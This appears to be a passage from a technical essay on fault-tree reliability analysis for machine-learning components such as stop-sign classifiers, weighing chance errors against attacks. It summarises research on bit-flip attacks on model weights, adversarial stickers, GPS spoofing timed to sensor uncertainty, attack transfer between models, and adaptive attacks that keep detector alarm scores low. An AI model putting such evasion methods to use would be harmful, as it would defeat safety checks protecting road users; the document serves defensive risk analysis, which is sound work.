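To estimate the natural risk, engineers flip bits in software and record how often the network's answers become wrong. They test a random sample because trying every bit with every input would take far too long. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of a flip depends on the number that the bit belongs to. A common format uses 32 bits for each number, eight of which record its scale as a power of two. Flipping the highest of these eight turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ but turns 2 into 0. Flipping the bit three places lower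 turns 0.5 into about 0.000008 but 2 into 131,072. Bires and colleagues flipped each of these two bits 65,536 times in one layer of a small network. The flips had almost no effect on accuracy for some ranges of values but reduced it sharply for others.

Their method sorts the values in a layer into ranges that react similarly and shares out the tests among them. The number of tests for a range is proportional to

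W × √(r(1 − r))

where W is the share of values in the range and r is a score from 0 to 1 for how drastically a flip changes the number. Ranges with r near 0 or 1 need few tests because the outcome is nearly certain. A range with a tenth of the values and r = 0.5 gets about as many tests as one with half of the values and r = 0.01. The results, weighted by how common each range is, give the failure rate for the layer. The method needed up to 72 times fewer flips than an earlier one, and for a small network it also came closer to the true rate, which Bires and colleagues had obtained by testing every flip on 5,000 images. Their simulations flip one bit at a time, whereas a real hardware fault can flip several neighbouring bits.

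The estimate is an average over random flips, much as the natural error rate is an average over the operational profile, but an attacker has no reason to choose bits at random. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan compared random and chosen flips on a network that classifies ImageNet photographs and has 93 million bits of parameters. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while flipping 13 carefully chosen bits lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes. Thirteen random flips would hit exactly those bits about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. Other sets of bits would surely do similar damage, but the test with 100 random flips suggests that they are also very rare.

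That attack was a calculation on a stored model, but *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker could flip bits in the memory of a real Nvidia graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large networks. A single flipped bit could cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker needed to run programs on the same processor and could flip only a few bits, whose positions varied from chip to chip. The risk is therefore mainly to shared computers in data centres. A car's computer usually runs only the manufacturer's software, so an attacker would first have to get a program into the car.

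The comparison separates how often bits flip from how likely a flip is to cause a misreading. A leaf for "parameter bits flipped" that merges chance and attack could have the right frequency and still give a badly wrong probability for the misreading, because the probability that a flip causes one is close to 0 for a random flip and can be close to 1 for a chosen flip. The random campaign gives engineers this probability for the fault branch. For the attack branch, they need to search for the most damaging flips that an attacker could produce on that hardware. Even then, 13 is only the smallest number of flips that Rakin, He and Fan found, and a better search might find a smaller number.

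Error-correcting memory can still protect against both chance errors and attacks. It stores extra bits that let it detect and repair a single flipped bit, whatever the cause. Nvidia advised its customers to turn it on after learning of the attack. It somewhat reduces speed and usable memory, and an attacker who can flip several bits in the same small block may get past it, which random faults rarely do.

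## Telling from an observed error whether an attack caused it

Researchers who attack a model in an experiment know which errors they caused, but engineers who collect cases of missed stop signs from cars on the road have only an image and a wrong output for each, and must work out the cause. If they can't, field records will not give them separate numbers for the chance and attack leaves of a split tree.

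For some errors, it is impossible to tell from the image alone whether an attack caused them. In the first section's example of a stop sign missed at dusk, the error is natural if a driver happens on the scene and an attack if someone sends the car there on purpose. The image is the same in both cases, so a program that examines only the image cannot distinguish them. Attacks that use stickers are easier to identify because they leave marks that a program, or a person who visits the sign, could find.

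### Detectors for unfamiliar and attacked inputs

A classifier usually computes a score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest detector of out-of-distribution inputs raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. Researchers often grade detectors by the chance that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. This measure, the AUROC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

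*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) tested the simple detector on a CIFAR-10 network. The detector scored 92.4% on pictures of clothing, which the network was not trained on. It scored 14.4%, far worse than guessing, on images from an attack that works in many small steps, because the attack had made the network more confident than it was on ordinary images.

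Another kind of out-of-distribution detector does better, but it too is worse at detecting attacks than unfamiliar images. It uses a network trained on unrelated images to spread its probability evenly over the classes when an input is unfamiliar. *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (Gorbett and Blanchard, 2020) reports that this detector scored at least 99% on three sets of unfamiliar images but only 75% and 82% on two of the attacks tested.

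Both studies aimed to build one detector for every kind of error. Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small network to predict from the logits whether the classifier was right. It scored 97.9% on the many-step attack but 69.8% on ordinary errors. Gorbett and Blanchard trained a linear classifier on the activity of the network's last hidden layer and its output probabilities, and reached 97% on all kinds of error combined. Such a detector suits a merged leaf because its alarm means that the answer is probably wrong, whatever the cause.

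Gorbett and Blanchard also tried to tell the kinds of error apart, as a split tree requires. Using the highest probability alone, they scored 52% to 68%, little better than guessing. A linear classifier using the full activity of the hidden layer scored 94% to 100%, and it separated ordinary errors from a one-step attack perfectly. This is good evidence that different causes can leave different traces inside a network. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of the same attack. When they left that attack out of the training data, the score for distinguishing it from correctly classified images fell from 99.9% to 82.2%. They expect an attack aimed at the hidden layer to defeat the method.

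### A detector that needs no examples of attacks

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) detect attacks without needing labelled examples of them. They observed that an attack tends to change a network's internal signals sharply at a few layers, whereas harmless changes such as cropping affect the layers more evenly. Their detector makes two checks. First, small helper networks, trained only on ordinary images, try to reconstruct the signals of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and a large mismatch at a few layers is suspicious. Second, the detector transforms the image slightly and measures whether the answer changes more than the internal signals do. It converts the two results to a common scale, squares them and adds them.

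To set the alarm threshold, the engineers rank the scores of n ordinary images from lowest to highest and choose the one at position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 5,000 images, this is the 4,751st score. About 5% of new ordinary images will then trigger a false alarm, if they come from the same distribution as the ranked images.

At that threshold, the detector caught 89% of images from a standard collection of strong attacks and 99% from another attack. Weak random noise left the false-alarm rate at about 5%, but noise of up to 32 steps on the 0-to-255 scale raised it to 17.5%. This happened even though Yun and colleagues had kept only images whose classification the noise did not change. In a second test, false alarms reached 35% under a different kind of random noise and 79% on pixelated images. Blur, brightness and contrast had little effect.

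Resetting the threshold using images with the same disturbance brought the rate back to about 5%. A car would need a suitable threshold for each kind of weather, and a higher threshold can let more attacks through. In a related analysis that compared each image with its undisturbed original, a threshold based on noisy images caught 80% of attacks, and one based on cropped images caught 96%.

An attacker who knows the detector can do much more damage. Yun and colleagues tested an attack that tried to make the classifier wrong while keeping the alarm score low. The system stayed correct or raised an alarm on only 21% to 23% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. Adversarial training of the classifier raised this share to 75–94%, depending on the classifier and the attack, but such training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

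### The chance that one missed sign is an attack

In the stop-sign example, 200 million encounters produce about 20,000 natural misses and 100 attacked ones. Before any investigation, the chance that a given miss is an attack is therefore 100 in 20,100, or about 0.5%. Bayes' rule gives the chance after an alarm:

P(attack | alarm) = 100d / (100d + 20,000f)

where d is the share of attacked misses that trigger the alarm and f is the share of natural misses that do. With d at 89% and f at 5%, the alarm flags 89 attacked misses and 1,000 natural ones, so only 8.2% of the flagged misses are attacks.

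But 5% is the false-alarm rate for all ordinary images, most of which the classifier reads correctly. The calculation should use the rate for images it misreads, which can be inferred from the accuracy figures that Yun and colleagues report. Their classifier was right on 92.5% of ordinary images, and right with no alarm on 88.7%, so 3.8% were read correctly but flagged. If the detector flagged exactly 5% of ordinary images, the other 1.2% came from the 7.5% that the classifier misread. The detector therefore flagged about 16% of natural errors, about four times its rate on correct answers. This makes sense because one part of the detector's score rises when the classifier is undecided.

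The table applies these figures to the stop signs. The figures come from tests on small photographs, so they only illustrate the size of the effect.

| Natural misses that trigger the alarm | Flagged natural misses (of 20,000) | Flagged attacked misses (of 100) | Attacks among flagged misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, the nominal rate | 1,000 | 89 | 8.2% |
| 16%, inferred for misread images | 3,200 | 89 | 2.7% |
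| 35%, the rate under random noise | 7,000 | 89 | 1.3% |
| 79%, the rate on pixelated images | 15,800 | 89 | 0.6% |
| 16%, with an attacker who knows the detector | 3,200 | 21 | 0.7% |

In the last two rows, the alarm is almost worthless as evidence, because the chance of an attack was already 0.5% without it.

A flagged miss would be more likely an attack than not only if the detector flagged at most 0.44% of natural misses. To show that it meets this limit, engineers would need to test it on about 680 natural misses without a false alarm. At 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, collecting them would take nearly 7 million encounters, and engineers would have to know that all 680 were natural. Gorbett and Blanchard had only 475 ordinary errors from their CIFAR-10 network, so even if a detector flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

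The same detector is far more useful where attacks are common. If someone has tampered with 1 sign in 5,000, attacks cause half of all misses. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, they cause 85% of the misses that the detector flags.

### Investigation after the event

Investigators can also use evidence from outside the image. *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2019) studies this for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and waterworks. Operators often mistake an attack for a technical failure at first, partly because failures are much more common. Bayes' rule supports that first guess, but if it is wrong, the operator may replace a sensor and leave the attacker's way in open.

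The researchers, most of them at TU Delft, designed a Bayesian network with three layers. The top layer contains contributory factors, which are conditions that make an attack or a failure more likely. The middle layer has one node for the cause, which can be an attack, a technical failure or something else, such as human error. The bottom layer contains the results of tests that operators run after noticing the problem. Safety and security experts find such networks hard to discuss, so they first fill in a fishbone diagram, which shows possible causes on branches, and the analyst converts it into a network.

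Chockalingam and colleagues use the example of a Dutch floodgate whose sensor reports the wrong water level. Weak control over access to the sensor suggests an attack, poor maintenance suggests a failure, and outdated technology contributes to both. One test is to clean the sensor and see whether its readings become correct. In the worked case, outsiders could easily reach a well-maintained sensor, and operators found abnormalities at other locations too, so the Bayesian network rated an attack as the most likely cause. The probabilities were illustrative, and the network was not tested on real incidents. The one real attack they describe, in which intruders damaged a blast furnace at a German steel mill, was not hard to classify because the intruders were known to have come through the office network.

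The cause of the ski lift accident in Gudauri, described in the second section, is harder to determine. In the Delft network, the internet exposure of the lift vendor's control systems would be a contributory factor. It makes an attack more plausible, but the systems would have been exposed whether or not anyone attacked the lift. To determine the cause, investigators would need evidence that an attack would leave and a failure would not, such as a record of commands that no operator sent.

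The best test for a stop sign is to inspect it. Suppose inspectors find suspicious stickers at 95% of misses caused by attacks and at 1 in 1,000 natural misses, where somebody put up a harmless sticker. Finding stickers then raises the chance of an attack from 0.5% to 83%. If inspectors visited only the signs behind misses flagged by a detector with a 16% false-alarm rate, they would investigate about 3,300 misses instead of 20,100 and still reach 89 of the 100 caused by attacks. Inspectors would reach only about 21 if the attackers knew the detector. Repeated misses at one sign would not prove an attack, since a branch in front of the sign can also make car after car miss it.

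### When the attack changes only one copy of a signal

Some systems make the cause easier to recognise. In *A Non-Parametric Cumulative Sum Approach for Online Diagnostics of Cyber Attacks*, Wang, Di Maio and Zio simulated a lead-cooled nuclear reactor whose coolant temperature sensor sends one copy of each reading to the controller and another to a monitor. A faulty sensor corrupts both copies, while the simulated attacks corrupted only the controller's.

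The method adds up deviations from the normal temperature separately for the controller's and the monitor's copies of the reading. It resets each sum to zero whenever it would become negative and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. If both copies trigger an alarm at nearly the same time, the method diagnoses a sensor fault. In one simulated attack, the alarms came 66 seconds apart, because the monitor's copy changed only after the controller had acted on false readings and altered the real temperature. In 800 runs, half with faults and half with attacks that imitated them, the method was wrong in 2.9% of cases at best.

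That figure also depends on how common attacks are. If the method misdiagnosed 2.9% of faults and 2.9% of attacks, and only 1 event in 200 were an attack, about 14% of the events it diagnosed as attacks would actually be attacks. The method also fails if the attacker corrupts the signal before the system copies it, as stickers do, because they appear in every copy of the camera image.

An operator also has to interpret the diagnostic tool's output and may misread it, so Di Maio and Zio (2020), in *Considering the human operator cognitive process for the interpretation of diagnostic outcomes*, add a model of the operator. Ayodeji et al. (2020) note that a change in a plant's readings may come from normal operation, a developing fault, sensor drift, an attack, or several of these at once. Similarly, if a sign has both snow and stickers on it, an error in reading it does not fit neatly under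 either the chance leaf or the attack leaf.

### Attacks in the record of natural errors

Engineers who can't tell which misses were caused by attacks may count them all as natural. In the stop-sign example, they would then overestimate the natural error rate by only 0.5%, but if someone had tampered with 1 sign in 5,000, their estimate would be twice the true rate. They might then retrain the classifier on snowy images, which would do little to prevent misses caused by stickers.

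Deleting the flagged misses from the record can make the measured miss rate less accurate. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, deletion would remove 3,200 natural misses along with 89 attacked ones, and the measured rate would be about 0.84 in 10,000, which is 16% too low. Deletion brings the estimate closer to the truth only if people have tampered with more than about 1 sign in 35,000.

The engineers could instead use the total number of alarms, without deciding the cause of any single miss. If F is the share of all misses that trigger the alarm, the share of misses that are attacks is

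(F − f) / (d − f)

With d at 89% and f at 16%, an attacked share of 0.5% would raise F only from 16.0% to about 16.4%. Engineers would need some 40,000 recorded misses, or 400 million encounters, to distinguish this rise from chance. They would also need to know f to within a few tenths of a percentage point, but Yun and colleagues found that noise and pixelation changed the false-alarm rate by tens of points. If attacks caused half the misses, F would be about 52%, and a few dozen recorded misses could reveal the difference.

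Wang, Di Maio and Zio, in *Failure-on-Demand Probability and Malfunction Rate Estimation*, propose a comparison that needs no detector. They use a fault tree without attacks to calculate how often a reactor's shutdown system should fail by chance. A higher rate in operation can then reveal attacks that staff have recorded as failures. According to the tree, the system fails to send a shutdown signal about once in 640,000 demands, too rarely for any plant to notice a moderate increase. False shutdown signals are a better test. The rates they list add up to about one every 12 years, so two in one year would happen by chance only about once in 300 years of operation.

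For stop signs, engineers would compare the miss rate on the road with the rate from drives past signs they had just inspected. If 1 sign in 5,000 had been tampered with, 200,000 encounters would produce about 40 misses instead of the expected 20. At the example's rate of 1 in a million, they would need more than a billion encounters to detect the difference. More snow or new roadworks could also cause extra misses, so an excess can justify an investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

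### What field records can supply

These calculations favour entering field data in the merged leaf. Engineers can estimate the total miss rate without deciding what caused each miss, and the estimate is correct for the period in which they collected the records, provided that the car detects its own misses. They can't reliably divide that rate between chance and attack when attacks are rare, and the detectors that might separate the two work worst in noise and against attackers who know how the detectors work.

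Defenders of split branches can reply that they do not need to sort the records. Engineers can measure the attack success rate by deliberate testing, and the natural error rate on inspected signs. Inspectors can estimate the share of signs that people have tampered with by visiting randomly chosen signs, whether or not any car missed them. If they find no tampering on 30,000 signs, the share is probably below 1 in 10,000. At an attack success rate of 1 in 2, attacks would then add at most 0.5 in 10,000 to the miss rate, half as much as chance does.

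This reply is convincing for stickers, although a survey covers only the past and attackers may become more active. It does not work for the stop sign at dusk. An attacker who sends a car there leaves nothing on the sign for an inspector to find, and a driver who was there by chance might record the same image. Unless investigators learn of the attacker's plan some other way, they can enter such a miss only in a merged leaf.

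## How the choice of tree changes the result when a second check is present

For the classifier alone, all three ways of drawing the tree (a merged leaf that allows for attacks, split branches under an OR gate, and a weakness with two triggers) give a miss probability of about 1 in 10,000. Even full dependence between natural and attacked misses changes this by at most a factor of two.

An AND gate is much more sensitive to dependence between its inputs. Two rare events may never coincide, or they may coincide every time the rarer one occurs. In the stop-sign tree, the classifier misses 100.5 signs in a million and the map check misses 10,000. If they fail independently, the vehicle runs 1.005 signs in a million. If the map lacked every sign that the classifier missed, the vehicle would run 100.5, a hundred times as many, even though each leaf's probability would be unchanged.

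### An attacker who consults the map

If the map check fails independently, attacks cause only 0.5% of the run stop signs. That figure assumes that people put stickers on signs without regard to the map. Suppose instead that an attacker tampers only with signs that the map lacks. Cars still meet a tampered sign once in a million encounters, and the stickers still fool the classifier half the time, but the map check now fails at every one of these signs:

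natural errors: 0.0001 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

attacks: 0.000001 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in a million

The vehicle now runs 1.5 signs in a million, and attacks cause a third of them. The four numbers that define the example are the same as before. The calculation needs a fifth, the share t of tampered signs that are missing from the map. With e for the natural error rate, m for the map check's miss rate, a for the share of encounters with a tampered sign and s for the attack success rate, the probability of the top event is approximately

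e·m + a·s·t

When the attacker ignores the map, t equals m. The difference grows as tampering becomes more common. If 1 encounter in 5,000 involves a tampered sign, attackers who ignore the map add 1 run sign per million encounters, and attackers who consult it add 100.

An analyst with a merged leaf can get the right total only by changing the map check's leaf from 1%, its miss rate over all signs, to 1.5%, its miss rate over the signs that the classifier misses. The 1.5% is an average over natural misses, where the map check fails 1% of the time, and attacked misses, where it always fails, so the analyst would have to recalculate it whenever the amount of tampering changed. If 1 sign in 100,000 were tampered with, the figure would be 5.7%.

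Split branches can show the targeting, but only if the map has a different leaf in each cut set:

vehicle runs the sign = (natural miss AND map check misses) OR (attacked miss AND attacker chose a sign missing from the map)

Inserting an OR gate in the usual way produces a different tree, with a single leaf for the map check above both branches. The map check then has the same probability for both branches, and the result is 1.005 in a million.

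In a Bayesian network, the analyst can draw an arrow from "sign missing from the map" to "someone has tampered with the sign". The probability of tampering is then 1 in 10,000 for signs missing from the map and zero for all others. This dependence does not involve the classifier's weakness, because the map check is not a learned component and cannot have the same weakness.

Targeted attacks would also be missing from the field records that favoured the merged leaf in the previous section, although those records would contain about 99% of the natural misses. A car detects that its classifier has missed a sign mainly by comparing the result with the map, and if the map lacks the sign, there is no disagreement to record.

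Independence can also fail without an attacker. An earlier section assumed that 1 stop sign in 5,000 is a temporary one at roadworks and that the classifier misses half of these. If none of them are on the map, they alone cause 100 run stop signs per million encounters, far more than the attacker in the example does.

### Steiner's limit on mixed cut sets

Steiner advises turning attack-only cut sets into mixed ones, partly because a mixed cut set cannot be more probable than any of its chance events. He concludes that engineers can give a cut set low priority if it contains one extremely improbable event, even when they don't know all the other probabilities. In the stop-sign tree, the map check limits the mixed cut set's probability to at most 1 in 100.

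The limit of 1 in 100 is valid for an encounter drawn at random, whether or not the events are independent, because two events cannot occur together more often than either one occurs. The attacker who consults the map makes the vehicle run 0.5 signs per million encounters, far below this limit. But the limit is too loose for engineers who need to show that the vehicle runs fewer than a few signs in a million. They would multiply the probabilities instead, which is correct only if the events are independent.

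Steiner's limit does not hold when an attacker chooses the sign. Stickers on a randomly chosen sign make a passing car run it 1 time in 200, but on a sign missing from the map, the probability is 1 in 2, which is fifty times the limit.

The protection the chance event gives therefore depends on whether an attacker can find it. Someone who looks up 300 signs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the map lacks. In Steiner's controller example, the chance event is that the controller has no error handling, with a probability of 1 in 10 million. If this is the share of controllers with the defect, an attacker would have to examine about 30 million of them for the same 95% chance, so the limit is useful in practice. But if all the controllers run the same software, the figure can only be a measure of the engineers' confidence that the software handles errors. An attacker who examined one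 controller and found the defect could then attack them all. Faults that last only a moment are harder to exploit, because the attacker has to notice them and act in time.

### Attackers who see a failure before they act

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's model, which gives each fault leaf a probability and each attack leaf a cost, can represent this knowledge. For each attack step, the analyst lists the chance failures whose outcomes the attacker knows when deciding whether to take that step. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives the example of a system with two components that shuts down if either is disabled. To disable a component, the attacker must pay 10 to attack it, and the attack works only if the component has also failed by chance, which has probability 0.5.

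An attacker who has to decide before seeing any failures can attack one component for 10 and succeed 50% of the time, or both for 20 and succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who sees the failures before deciding attacks one failed component, or does nothing if neither has failed. This strategy also succeeds 75% of the time, but it never costs more than 10 and costs 7.5 on average. The maximum cost matters to someone with a fixed budget for a single attack, while the average cost matters to someone who attacks many similar systems.

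Partial knowledge gives most of the advantage. Suppose the attacker can see only the first component, attacks it if it has failed, and otherwise attacks the second. The chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, again 75%, at a cost of exactly 10.

For the stop sign, the chance failure is the gap in the map. If one car passes each sign, an attacker who ignores the map needs stickers on about 140 signs for an even chance that some car runs one, while an attacker who consults the map needs only one sign. The tree has the same gates and leaves for both attackers, so the analyst also has to record what the attacker knows to get the right probability.

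*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in real self-driving software. The software estimates the car's position by combining satellite signals, laser scans and motion sensors, so the other sensors can correct a false satellite signal. On a recorded drive, 71% of even the most effective false signals shifted the estimated position by less than 50 cm, while a car has to drift more than 90 cm to leave the road. The few shifts of over 2 metres all came when sensor noise and other inaccuracies had made the position estimate uncertain. With well-chosen settings and two minutes to work in, an attack that waited for such moments had a success rate of at least 97% for driving the car off the road and 91.3% for steering it into the wrong lane, on all six recorded drives. Averaging over all moments would have made the other sensors look like an effective check.

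An attacker can also corrupt one part of a system and wait for a chance failure in another. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) describes a motor controller with three channels, of which two must agree. Corrupting one channel causes no immediate failure, but the controller then fails as soon as either of the other two does. If each channel failed by chance with probability 1 in 1,000, an intact controller would fail about 3 times in a million and one with a corrupted channel about 2 times in 1,000.

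Gashi and colleagues leave this attack out of their calculations because routine checks on the messages would probably reveal it. A sign deleted from a stored map might go unnoticed for longer. Until someone restored it, cars would run that sign whenever they failed to detect it by chance, which would happen in 1 encounter in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million.

### A second classifier as the check

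A stored map and a camera classifier tend to fail for different reasons. This is less certain if the second check is another classifier applied to the same scene.

Software engineers have faced this problem for decades in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, examined the method's assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report that experiments found strongly correlated failures, and call claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct". If two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers therefore cannot conclude that both fail together only once in a million. The combined systems were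 still much more reliable on average than single programs.

According to the mathematical models that Littlewood and Strigini cite, receiving the same inputs is enough to correlate the failures of separately built systems. The partly covered signs from an earlier section show why. One stop sign in 500 is partly covered. Suppose that two classifiers each miss 2.8% of these and 1 in 23,000 of the others, and that their misses are independent within each group. Each classifier then misses about 1 sign in 10,000, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.01 double misses per million encounters. The covered signs alone produce

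(1/500) × 0.028² ≈ 1.6 per million

which is about 160 times as many. The classifiers have no connection with each other, but the same signs are hard for both.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend that each layer of defence be strongest against whatever is most likely to get through the others. Suppose the second classifier misses only 0.28% of covered signs but ten times as many ordinary signs as the first. Its overall miss rate is more than four times as high, but the signs that both classifiers miss fall from 1.6 to about 0.18 per million. Choosing the second classifier by its own error rate would therefore be a mistake.

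### How often different models make the same errors

Experiments with image classifiers confirm that some images are hard for all of them. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to diagnose skin conditions from magnified photographs. All five were wrong on the same 823 images. To estimate how many shared errors would occur by chance, they randomly redistributed each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, keeping its number of errors fixed. This produced about 0 to 3 shared errors.

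Six experienced dermatologists then examined 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their agreement with the correct diagnoses, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.08 for the difficult images and 0.61 for the others. Blur explains only some of the difficulty, because the dermatologists had trouble with image quality in just 18 of the 270 images. If an image lacks the information needed for a diagnosis, a sixth network would probably fail on it too.

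*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) gives similar evidence for images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. Among its ten models, the errors of any two overlapped by 0.471 on average. If this figure is the number of pixels both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, two equally accurate models with that overlap share about 64% of their errors. The overlap was higher, 0.537, among the four strongest models, despite their widely different designs. Most of the pixels that all ten models got wrong belonged to one class, which the models mistook for another.

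Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42.3% of the time on another (12.7% expected by chance). Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures.

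These percentages matter most for a voting system, which fails when several models agree on a wrong answer. In the stop-sign tree, the AND gate's condition is met when both classifiers miss the sign, whatever they take it for. Kim and colleagues' percentages don't include how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure closer to what an AND gate needs, which is the share of answer pairs with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer. Multiplying this share by the probability that at least one model is wrong gives the probability that both make the same mistake.

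Kim and colleagues report one result that resembles an AND gate. They had language models rank job applicants and assumed that each firm interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With a randomly chosen language model at each firm, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every shared rejection is a shared error.

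*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions with known answers. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 0.003% of questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

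All these tasks have far higher error rates than the stop-sign classifier, so the figures do not apply to it directly. They still make independent errors a poor default assumption for two learned components.

### How often one attack fools two models

An attack designed for one model may also fool another, which researchers call transfer. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 images to fool the network ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255. Images altered with a standard method fooled ResNet-50 99.9% of the time. The same images also fooled VGG-16, which has a broadly similar design, 57.9% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a very different design, 14.5% of the time.

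The older method's low success rate against the transformer was mainly a limitation of that method. A newer method in the same benchmark fooled the transformer on 90.6% of the images and VGG-16 on 98.8%. The older method's low rate is therefore weak evidence that a transformer is a good second check for a network like ResNet-50.

Adversarial training of the second model can reduce transfer considerably. *SCOOTER* (2025) reports that an attack optimized for transfer fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 108 of 2,966 images, or 3.6%. The rate also depends on which model the attacker starts from. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on two models that look at a computer screen and choose where to click. Attacks meant to cause any wrong click transferred 39% to 55% of the time in one direction and 14% to 17% in the other. Attacks meant to cause one particular wrong click transferred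 only 2% to 9% of the time. The figures for any wrong click are the relevant ones for a missed stop sign, because any wrong reading is enough to miss it.

Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars also tested transfer, because the attackers had designed their stickers on publicly available models. One of the attacks that worked every time on a car had transferred less than 20% of the time between models in its original paper, so transfer rates between research models are a poor guide to what will happen on a particular car. Evidence about attacks on vehicles with a second check is scarce. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combines several sensors.

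### What each drawing assumes about two classifiers

Suppose that a second classifier replaces the map check and that each classifier misses about 1 sign in 10,000. The three drawings, which agree about a single classifier, now give very different results:

| Drawing | Assumption about the two classifiers | Double misses per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| A merged leaf for each | All misses are independent | 0.01 |
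| Split branches with one shared leaf for tampering | Natural misses are independent, but both classifiers meet the same stickers | 0.26 |
| A weakness that both classifiers have or both lack | The weakness makes natural and attacked misses more likely in both | 4.4 |

With merged leaves, the analyst multiplies two probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 and gets about 0.01 expected misses per million encounters. With split branches, natural misses still contribute 0.01, but attacks add 0.25, because the one tampered sign per million encounters has to fool two classifiers, each with probability 0.5. Replacing the second classifier's 0.5 with a measured transfer rate changes the attack contribution to 0.07 at a rate of 14.5% and 0.49 at 98.8%. Both classifiers need to share one leaf for tampering, because separate leaves would model the stickers as two independent events and make the attack contribution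 almost zero.

For the shared weakness, the table uses the probabilities from the earlier example. A classifier has a 20% chance of being weak on covered signs, and it misses 10% of them if it is weak and 1% otherwise. If both classifiers learned from the same data and so share the weakness, they both miss a covered sign with probability 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.01², or 0.21%. Since 1 sign in 500 is covered, this gives 4.2 double misses per million encounters. Attacks add 0.23 per million by the same calculation, with a success rate of 90% against a weak classifier and 30% otherwise.

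At this low rate of tampering, the main difference between the trees comes from natural errors. If instead 1 encounter in 5,000 involves a tampered sign, attacks dominate. The tree with split branches and the tree with a shared weakness then both give about 50 double misses per million, while the tree with merged leaves gives 0.04, which is too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

An analyst who prefers merged leaves could use one leaf, "both classifiers miss the sign", and measure its probability directly. This needs no assumption about dependence, but it loses the reduction in testing that a fault tree allows when its causes are independent. To show that the second check fails on fewer than 1% of the signs that the classifier misses, the analyst would need about 300 natural misses, all caught by the second check. At 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, collecting 300 misses takes 3 million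 encounters, as many as testing the whole vehicle would.

Dependence between the two classifiers' errors is much easier to measure under attack, because engineers can produce the errors themselves. They can design 300 images that fool the first classifier and run the second one on them. The result applies only to the attack methods they tried, so they would have to repeat the test when researchers publish a better method.
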